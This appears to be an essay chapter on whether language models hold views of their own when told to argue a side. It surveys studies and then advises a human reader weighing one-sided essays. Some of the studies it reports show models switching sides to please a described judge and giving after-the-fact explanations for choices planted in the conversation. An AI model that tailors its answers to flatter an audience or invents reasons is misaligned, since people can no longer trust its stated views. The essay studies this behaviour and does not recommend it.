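To find out whether a model has a view, a researcher can ask it a question without assigning a side. Carro, Mester and colleagues did this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), before the debates with human judges that they published in 2026. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model each question five times and took its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the question to see whether the answer changed.

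They kept only the 145 questions on which all four models passed this test. So on more than half of the questions, at least one model changed its answer because of the wording. This counts against the view that models have settled opinions on everything, but the models still answered many questions consistently.

The researchers then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, and let it choose which side to defend. The models rarely abandoned their earlier answers when the prompt didn't describe the judge, but they switched sides much more often when it described a judge who would dislike those answers. For one model that had put duty ahead of retribution, the researchers described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

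Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as sycophancy. But the prompt also told the models that their goal was to win, and a human debater who could pick her side would think about the audience too. Switching under those instructions doesn't show that the earlier answers were empty. The models' behaviour without a described judge is better evidence, and it suggests they had a preferred side.

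The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides. The rules barred them from conceding, which models sometimes did when defending false answers in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and didn't play the vindictive character. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their earlier answers, in both debates and consultancies.

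But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those that went *against* the model's earlier answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers didn't tell GPT-5 which arguments matched that answer. They suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it seems to in people, though they doubt how far this applies to AI.

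A simpler explanation may be that the judge already leaned towards one answer. Across repeated trials of the same question, it chose the same answer 78 to 86 per cent of the time on average, even though the debaters changed. One of the questions is whether a judge in a story should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. Presumably all four models would refuse the bribe, and so would Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model arguing for refusal would then usually win while defending its own earlier answer, even if it argued no better than its opponent. This advantage could have disappeared with GPT-5, which had to assess the arguments rather than decide what the judge in the story should do.

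If that is right, the debates mainly show that models share many moral opinions. Carro and colleagues accept that their judge's prior beliefs probably mattered a lot, and they call their measure of belief relatively weak. The prompt also told the models to take a clear stance and not stay neutral, so even a model with no opinion had to give one.

### Whether an essay changes later answers

A model differs from a human debater in that writing an essay doesn't change the numerical settings that training produced. Unless the software saves a memory, the next conversation starts as it would have without the essay. Within the same conversation, however, the essay can have a very large effect on what the model writes later.

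In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, or about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it the next task was unrelated, asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", and had it rate Putin on four questions. In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, writing a favourable essay raised the rating by about one standard deviation compared with the control, and writing a hostile one lowered it by about as much.

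In the second study, with 900 conversations, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay in half of the cases. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The average ratings, in standard deviations, were:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 |
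| Hostile to Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

People in similar experiments usually change their minds more when they think they chose the essay, since someone following orders doesn't need to explain to herself why she wrote it. GPT-4o also shifted more when it had a supposed choice, and differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, didn't explain the result. Lehr and colleagues took this greater shift as a sign of something that works like a human self, though they left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

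This is less striking when the ratings are compared with the controls. Writing the favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 when GPT-4o had no choice, compared with 1.24 when it did. The hostile essay lowered the rating by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. About three-quarters of each effect therefore appeared without any choice. The researchers suggest that some of this may come from the essay remaining in the conversation, where a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely.

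Cummins and colleagues argue for this explanation in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reporting that an essay's slant affects GPT-4o's ratings no matter who wrote it. Lehr and colleagues answer in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they have new data against this claim and that they only ever said GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. Their dispute is mostly about the remaining quarter. The larger part of the shift gives little reason to think that GPT-4o came to hold the view it had argued, but shows that a performed assertion can affect an answer that is supposed to be sincere.

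Arguments that a model didn't write have similar effects. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models an argument for or against each of 62 political propositions and scored their opinions from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Mistral's average went from −0.28 with no argument to 0.79 with a supporting one and −0.58 with an opposing one. But the models' opinions didn't always move toward the argument. Supporting arguments left DeepSeek's average almost unchanged, and when opposing arguments were in the same prompt as the proposition, Llama's average rose slightly.

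Some opinions were also much firmer than others. The models hardly changed their answers on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but their answers on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation changed easily. A model can apparently have something like a settled view on some questions but not on others.

In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) swapped the arguments to test whether these shifts could just be a habit of agreeing with whatever the user supplies. Llama 3.3 70B initially agreed with the chosen viewpoint on only one of 30 controversial topics. It agreed on 14 when a short list of arguments for that viewpoint came before the question, but on only one when the list came from a different topic in the same subject area. So the content of the arguments mattered. But across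 the five models in the study, most answers that didn't already favour the viewpoint didn't change.

It is often reasonable to change one's mind because of a good argument. But these arguments were single plain sentences about well-known controversies, and a model's training data probably included most of them, along with the replies. Like the traffic engineer who has read every study, the model should learn little from a one-sided list.

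### Models and their own bad arguments

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, used questions with right answers, which makes it easier to tell when a changed answer is a mistake. They told each of seven models to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked the same model the question normally. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again.

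The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, gave up 17.5 per cent of its correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, gave up 97.3 per cent. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped some of them to spot the errors. Still, a barrister who writes a speech defending a client he knows is guilty isn't normally persuaded by it when he rereads it later.

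Telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session increased the average rate by 7.1 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 64.3 to 83.0 per cent. The text was the same, so nothing in the argument can explain the extra changes. The model seems to have treated its supposed authorship as testimony in favour of the answer, even though it had written the argument only because someone told it to.

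Models can also give a view more weight when it is presented as their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick with it, but this bias largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, likewise found that views influenced models' moral judgements more when the prompt presented those views as the models' own earlier judgements.

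Wang and Koch also found a limit on how far arguments move a model's answers. They had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then gave them arguments for other positions. When the argued position was one or two steps away, the models' average answers moved 30 to 50 per cent of the distance towards it. When it was at least four steps away, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent. This is some evidence of a prior view, since a pure advocate would have adopted whatever position was argued. On a small set of factual questions, three of the four models tested showed no clear effect of distance, and one of them, Qwen-3.7-Max, didn't move towards the wrong answer at all.

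### Confidence in the assigned side

The human debaters became more confident in their sides, and models do something similar. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two chances add up to 100 and accurate estimates would average 50. The models' estimates averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both models put their final chances at 75 or more.

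The models' average estimate of their chance of winning was too high even when they had reason to expect an equal contest. When they debated copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When the prompt also said that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, the average rose from 50.0 to 57.1. Human college debaters in an earlier study estimated their chances at about 65 per cent, though their estimates varied much more. In a separate test, asking the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise over the debate to about 3 points.

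These figures measure confidence in winning, not belief that the side is right. A barrister can be sure she will win an acquittal and just as sure that her client is guilty. The overconfidence does suggest that models are bad at judging their own cases while arguing them, so a model's estimate during a debate is a poor guide to the strength of its side.

### Whether there was a view to begin with

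A model may have had no view before it took a side. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the researchers told models to choose one of ten options secretly and name it later. The later answers were spread across all ten, as expected if the models had made no choice. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the conversation, the models gave about 99.9 per cent of their probability to it. Whichever option they named, the models then gave an explanation that fitted it, so the explanation was no evidence of why they had picked it.

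A written record may also explain some cases in which a model seems to know its own views. Besides testing people, Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake when their original reasons were still visible in the conversation. When the first answer was a label without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent when its reasons were visible. But six of the fifteen detected nearly every false claim in both conditions.

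An opinion about bypasses could differ from a secret choice, because training may have left the model with a strong tendency to answer one way. The ability to argue both sides is almost no evidence about whether the model has such a tendency. Suppose that 90 of every 100 debaters with a settled view on bypasses can argue either side well, and so can 95 of every 100 with no view. A debater's ability to do so then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, in favour of her having no view. The ability does show that she knows the main reasons on each side, which a person needs to know to reach a sensible view.

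Asking the model in ten separate conversations whether such bypasses reduce traffic, without assigning it a side, would be much more informative. If it had no view and picked yes or no at random each time, it would give the same answer in all ten only about 0.2 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰). If a model with a settled view gave the same answer in all ten 90 per cent of the time, that result would be about 460 times as likely from a model with a view as from one answering at random. The wording of the question would have to vary, because a model might tend to say yes however it was asked.

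Even ten matching answers wouldn't show that the model has *reasons* of its own, since it could repeat a verdict from its training and make up a justification each time, as people do when they defend a reversed survey answer. A test for reasons would have to change the facts. If the model attributes a bypass's success to a fall in traffic in the centre, it should answer differently about a similar town where traffic rose. A barrister who thinks her client is guilty because of the fingerprints would change her mind if they turned out to be someone else's, whichever side she had argued in court.

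## What a hearer should conclude from a good defence

Most people who ask a model for an argument never test whether it has a view of its own. They just need to decide what to make of the essay it gives them. Suppose a town councillor has two such essays. One argues that the town should charge drivers to enter its centre, a policy that residents have disputed for years. The other is about the coin the council tosses to settle tied votes, which somebody has discovered lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A colleague suggests tossing it twice. One side wins if it lands heads and then tails, the other wins if it lands tails and then heads, and they start again if both tosses match. The essay argues that this is unfair because heads is likelier on every toss, which gives an advantage to the side that needs heads first.

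A short calculation shows that the method is fair, but the councillor hasn't done the calculation. She finds both essays convincing and can't see anything wrong with either, yet she knows the model could have argued the opposite just as well. She might suspend judgement, keep her earlier view, stop trusting arguments, or ask the model for something different.

### Suspending judgement

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century AD, would have told her to suspend judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, sceptics of his school were skilled at finding an equal opposing argument for every argument. They expected this to lead to suspension of judgement and eventually to tranquillity. In the extracts in *Sextus Empiricus, The Sceptic, On Not Being Dogmatic*, he explains that two conflicting arguments have equal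 force, which translators call equipollence, when neither is more probable than the other.

The councillor finds the arguments for and against the coin method equally convincing, but only because she hasn't worked out the chances. One of them contains a mistake and the other could be a proof. That they seem equal is a fact about her, and two minutes of calculation could change it. Sextus might accept this, since he says that the sceptic only reports how things appear to him and makes no claims about external objects. But then his report gives nobody else a reason to suspend judgement, and it gives him no reason to expect the arguments to still seem equal after more work. Sextus also held that sceptics go on investigating. If so, it makes sense for her to suspend judgement about the coin method only until she has done the calculation.

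Two equal essays also don't justify moving to a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose a mathematician had already told the councillor that the method was fair, and she was 90 per cent sure of it. If the two essays together have a likelihood ratio of 1, her odds should stay at 9 to 1. Sextus would probably say that she should look for something to set against the mathematician's word too. That is consistent, but he then needs *everything* on the two sides to balance, and a pair of short essays is only a small part of that.

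Suspending judgement is more attractive for the traffic charge, where there are real considerations on both sides and she may not know how to weigh them. But the council still has to vote, and if she abstains and the proposal fails, drivers will keep entering the centre for free, which is one of the two options. She can vote without deciding whether the charge would work, for example by supporting a one-year trial because the council could easily reverse it.

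### Keeping one's earlier view

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) defends a more stubborn response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first posted in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading similar authors, whose theories were equally convincing but couldn't all be true. Noah's Flood, for example, couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

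He had, in effect, measured how easily false arguments convinced him. If ten mutually exclusive theories all seem proven, at least nine of the apparent proofs are bad. The councillor could run a similar test by asking the model to argue, in separate conversations, that the side needing heads first wins 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. If she finds all three arguments convincing, she has learned not to rely on feeling convinced when the question is about chance.

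Alexander says that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing an argument is and "stick with my prior", meaning the probability he gave the claim beforehand. This is right when the likelihood ratio is 1 and he has learned nothing else from the argument. But his prior was good because it came from professional historians. The councillor's view of the charge may come from a leaflet she read ten years ago, and keeping it would favour whichever advocate reached her first. Her prior on the coin is probably worth very little, because that question comes from a set used by Jones and colleagues, on which people did no better than guessing overall.

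Alexander uses this response only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he thinks people who are easier to out-argue should use it more widely. One drawback he sees is that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, so people there who reject weird claims would go on believing in astrology. He suspects that people who always follow a good argument are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but that only they can discover when something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

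A law student commenting under the essay cites *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student found the legal and scientific arguments for sterilisation very convincing. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thinks Butler was right but can't say whether this was because of his Catholicism, his bad temper or luck.

### Knowing that an argument is misleading

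In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people can know an argument is misleading without finding its flaw. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for someone who has spent time on it, finds each step compelling and can't say what is wrong with it. Many people have this experience with trick proofs that 1 = 0, until they notice that one step divides by zero. Fantl also describes a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer can't explain how they got there, but he still knows that he committed the murder.

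Fantl thinks the same can be true of controversial beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines don't cause autism. His reasoning uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. If M means that an argument is misleading and AF means that it is apparently flawless, then:

P(M, given AF) = P(AF, given M) × P(M) ÷ P(AF)

Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure, on the word of medical experts, that vaccines don't cause autism. She therefore gives a statistical argument that they do a 95 per cent chance of being misleading. She knows little about statistics, so she would find the argument apparently flawless 80 per cent of the time if it were sound and 60 per cent of the time if it were misleading. Then:

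P(AF) = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.61

P(M, given AF) = 0.57 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.93

Failing to find a flaw should therefore hardly change her mind. Suppose a statistician starts with the same 95 per cent confidence, but only 5 per cent of misleading arguments seem flawless to him. If he can't find a flaw in this one, the probability that it is misleading falls to about 54 per cent. Fantl concludes that amateurs can sometimes keep their knowledge when experts would lose it.

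The woman can stay confident partly because she never studied statistics, and she knows that an expert with the same experience would have to think again. This seems to reward ignorance, but her ignorance also deprives her of a check that would be useful in all but a few cases, where it would mislead her. On these figures, the statistician would find a flaw, or think he had, about 91 per cent of the time, and would then become more confident than before.

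If the woman is a poor judge of arguments, it may also seem odd for her to trust her own reasons. Fantl answers that people are better at judging some kinds of evidence than others. She can find out what medical experts agree on even if she can't assess the statistics. This reply doesn't work when both sides rely on the same kind of evidence. For example, someone who believes that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has seen one has to reconsider if he sees such a mammal.

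Fantl also permits people to dismiss an argument only when it is against something they know. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) accepts that his advice is incomplete for anyone who can't tell whether they know. The councillor probably doesn't know that the traffic charge would be a mistake, since this depends on a forecast and on how she weighs different people's interests. She might also feel certain of something false, such as that no bent coin can be fair, and so dismiss a sound proof. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were often wrong when they felt nearly certain.

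### Kripke's paradox and the charge of dogmatism

In 1972, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented a paradox that makes this response look much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives roughly this example. A driver knows that her car is in the car park, so any evidence that it isn't there is misleading. She should disregard evidence she knows is misleading. So when Doug, a reliable colleague, reports seeing a truck tow away a car just like hers, she should ignore him. By the same reasoning, she should ignore a phone call from the towing company and her own failure to find the car.

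The philosopher Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug spoke, the driver knew where her car was, so she also knew that a report like his would be misleading. Once he had spoken, she no longer knew either of these things. Most philosophers of knowledge accepted this. But Kripke pointed out that Harman's reply doesn't stop a quick-thinking dogmatist from avoiding the evidence, for example by covering her ears when she sees Doug coming. A reader who refuses to ask for the opposing essay in case it changes her mind is doing much the same thing.

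The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that gathering evidence maximises expected value if it takes almost no time, effort or money. A model can write an opposing essay in seconds, so the councillor can't easily claim that getting one takes too long. Studying and checking the essay takes longer, which may be a good reason to stop on a question that matters little.

Fantl accepts the principle that people should disregard arguments they know are misleading, and with it what he calls the "unpalatable dogmatist conclusion". He thinks Harman's answer works best for surprising evidence, such as Doug's report, which the driver had no reason to expect. But anyone with a controversial belief should expect that some clever person could produce an argument against it that they can't fault. If they know the belief is true even though they should expect this, meeting such an argument will often make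 little difference to that knowledge.

Language models make such arguments even less surprising, because people can request them on demand. Although an argument's existence and polish are unsurprising, it may still contain new information, and Fantl allows that an argument's specific content can sometimes destroy knowledge. If an essay reports that medical experts have changed their advice about a vaccine, and a reader confirms this, she can't dismiss the change on the grounds that a model can write anything.

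A hearer can also discount an essay without being dogmatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an auditor who expects a biased list of facts and ignores it when it arrives. He does so because he has evidence about the list, not just because he already knows the answer. The councillor knows that she asked the model for one side, so she has a similar reason to give its selection of facts less weight. She can check herself by asking whether she would discount the essay equally if she agreed with it.

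### Hating arguments

A person who has changed her mind too many times might give up on arguments altogether. In Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates warns his friends about this on the day of his execution. He has been arguing that the soul is immortal, and objections from Simmias and Cebes have shaken his listeners. Before answering them, he says that no worse evil can happen to anyone than becoming a "misologist", a hater of argument.

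Socrates compares misologists, who hate arguments, with people who hate humanity. Someone who knows little about people trusts a man completely and then finds him false. After this has happened many times, especially with close friends, he decides that nobody is any good. A misologist has no skill with arguments. Over and over, he believes one and later decides that it is false, "whether it really is so or not". Socrates says that people who spend their time in disputation are most at risk. They come to think that they alone have discovered that nothing is sound, and that everything goes up and down like the tide in the Euripus, a Greek strait.

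Alexander's experience with Velikovsky began the same way, but he stopped trusting himself on one subject and still trusts his reason on most others. This is closer to what Socrates recommends. Socrates thinks that if some arguments are sound, it would be sad for a man who could have learned to recognise them to blame arguments in general instead of his own lack of skill.

This diagnosis fits the coin very well. The councillor was fooled because she didn't know how to combine two chances, which she could learn in an afternoon. It fits the traffic charge less well, because even a reader skilled in logic can't tell from a single essay which facts it leaves out, such as what happened to shops in other towns.

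There is also a logical problem with rejecting all argument. *Socrates on the Moral Mischief of Misology* finds Socrates' moral objections inconclusive, but points out that nobody should dismiss argument as a way to the truth without a strong reason. Any such reason would be an argument, which assumes that at least some reasoning is good. This is a problem for someone who argues that all arguments are worthless, but not for someone who has stopped listening or who distrusts only arguments for an assigned side.

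Someone who has stopped listening to arguments will still form opinions, though. The councillor might vote with her party or follow the colleague she likes best, and neither is obviously connected to whether the charge would reduce traffic. In the coin example, she would be rejecting the multiplication that could settle the question.

Socrates also admits he fears that his approaching death is making him contentious about the soul. That gives his friends good reason to examine his arguments carefully, but not to ignore them. The councillor can treat the model's arguments the same way, since she told it which side to argue.

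### Asking for something different

The councillor can also ask the model for the opposite case and for the strongest objections to each essay. Fantl gives a reason for this in his advice to academic writers. Readers who know little about a subject should expect misleading arguments to seem flawless to them, so they are right to hesitate even when an argument is sound. A good writer presents one devastating objection after another, which teaches these readers how to judge the evidence.

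Suppose the councillor is undecided, and finds no flaw in 80 per cent of sound arguments and 60 per cent of misleading ones. Finding no flaw in an argument then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.33, which raises the probability of its conclusion from 50 to 57 per cent. If the objections teach her to find flaws in all but 20 per cent of misleading arguments, the ratio becomes 4 and the probability rises to 80 per cent. But a model might supply weak objections with easy answers, which would make her more confident without making her a better judge. She could reduce this risk by asking the model to attack the essay in a new conversation.

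Next, she can look for steps that she can verify without trusting the model. For the coin, these are two multiplications, assuming that one toss doesn't affect the next:

P(heads, then tails) = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21

P(tails, then heads) = 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

The essay was right that heads is more likely on the first toss, but it left out that the side that needs heads first then needs tails, which is less likely. If she doesn't trust the calculation, she can make 200 pairs of tosses. About 84 of the pairs should be mixed, and each side should win about 42 of them. If the side that needs heads first won 70 per cent of the mixed pairs, it would win about 59.

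The essay on the traffic charge has fewer steps like this. It might say that 8,000 drivers a day, paying £2 each on 250 days a year, would bring in £4 million. The councillor can check the multiplication, but she can't learn from it how many drivers would still come if they had to pay. She needs to look for evidence of that number, because the prediction depends on it. She can spend less time on a sentence about the history of the high street, since the conclusion would be no weaker without it.

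Looking up the important claims can expose invented evidence, but not a misleading selection of true statements. Suppose ten similar towns have introduced a charge, and traffic fell in five and rose in five. An essay in favour could truthfully describe three towns where it fell, and the opposing essay could truthfully describe three where it rose. After reading both, the councillor would know that the results were mixed, but she wouldn't have heard about four of the towns.

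The councillor would do better to ask for the results in *every* town of a certain size that has introduced a charge since a certain date. Because she chooses the rule before she sees the results, an advocate can't pick the towns to suit his side. A model might still miss some towns or get their results wrong, so she should compare its list with an official one.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
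|---|---|---|
| Ask for the opposite case | Facts and objections that the first essay left out | Mistakes in both essays and facts that neither mentions |
| Look up the main claims | Invented or misreported evidence | True statements chosen to mislead |
| Work through the steps | Bad reasoning and wrong sums | False figures at the start |
| Choose the cases before seeing the results | Examples picked to suit one side | Whether those cases resemble this one |

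Checking also helps the councillor decide how far to trust the model next time. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed feedback to become wary of an unreliable adviser, and looking up even a few claims gives her some of that feedback.

### Combining the responses

The calculation settles the question about the coin. Whether the councillor had suspended judgement or was sure that the method was unfair, she should now believe it is fair. If she couldn't follow the calculation, the next best thing would be to ask a mathematician and keep that answer when she read another fluent essay.

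No check will settle the question of the traffic charge so neatly, but she can divide it into smaller questions. She can look up whether traffic fell in other towns. She can only forecast whether it would fall in hers, and if the record is mixed, she can reasonably suspend judgement. Whether quieter streets would be worth the cost to people who drive to work depends partly on what matters more. She may keep her earlier view on that, though she could still reconsider if either essay mentions people she had forgotten, such as night-shift workers who have no bus home.

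She won't have time to check everything before the vote, so she should start with the claims that would change her vote if they were false.
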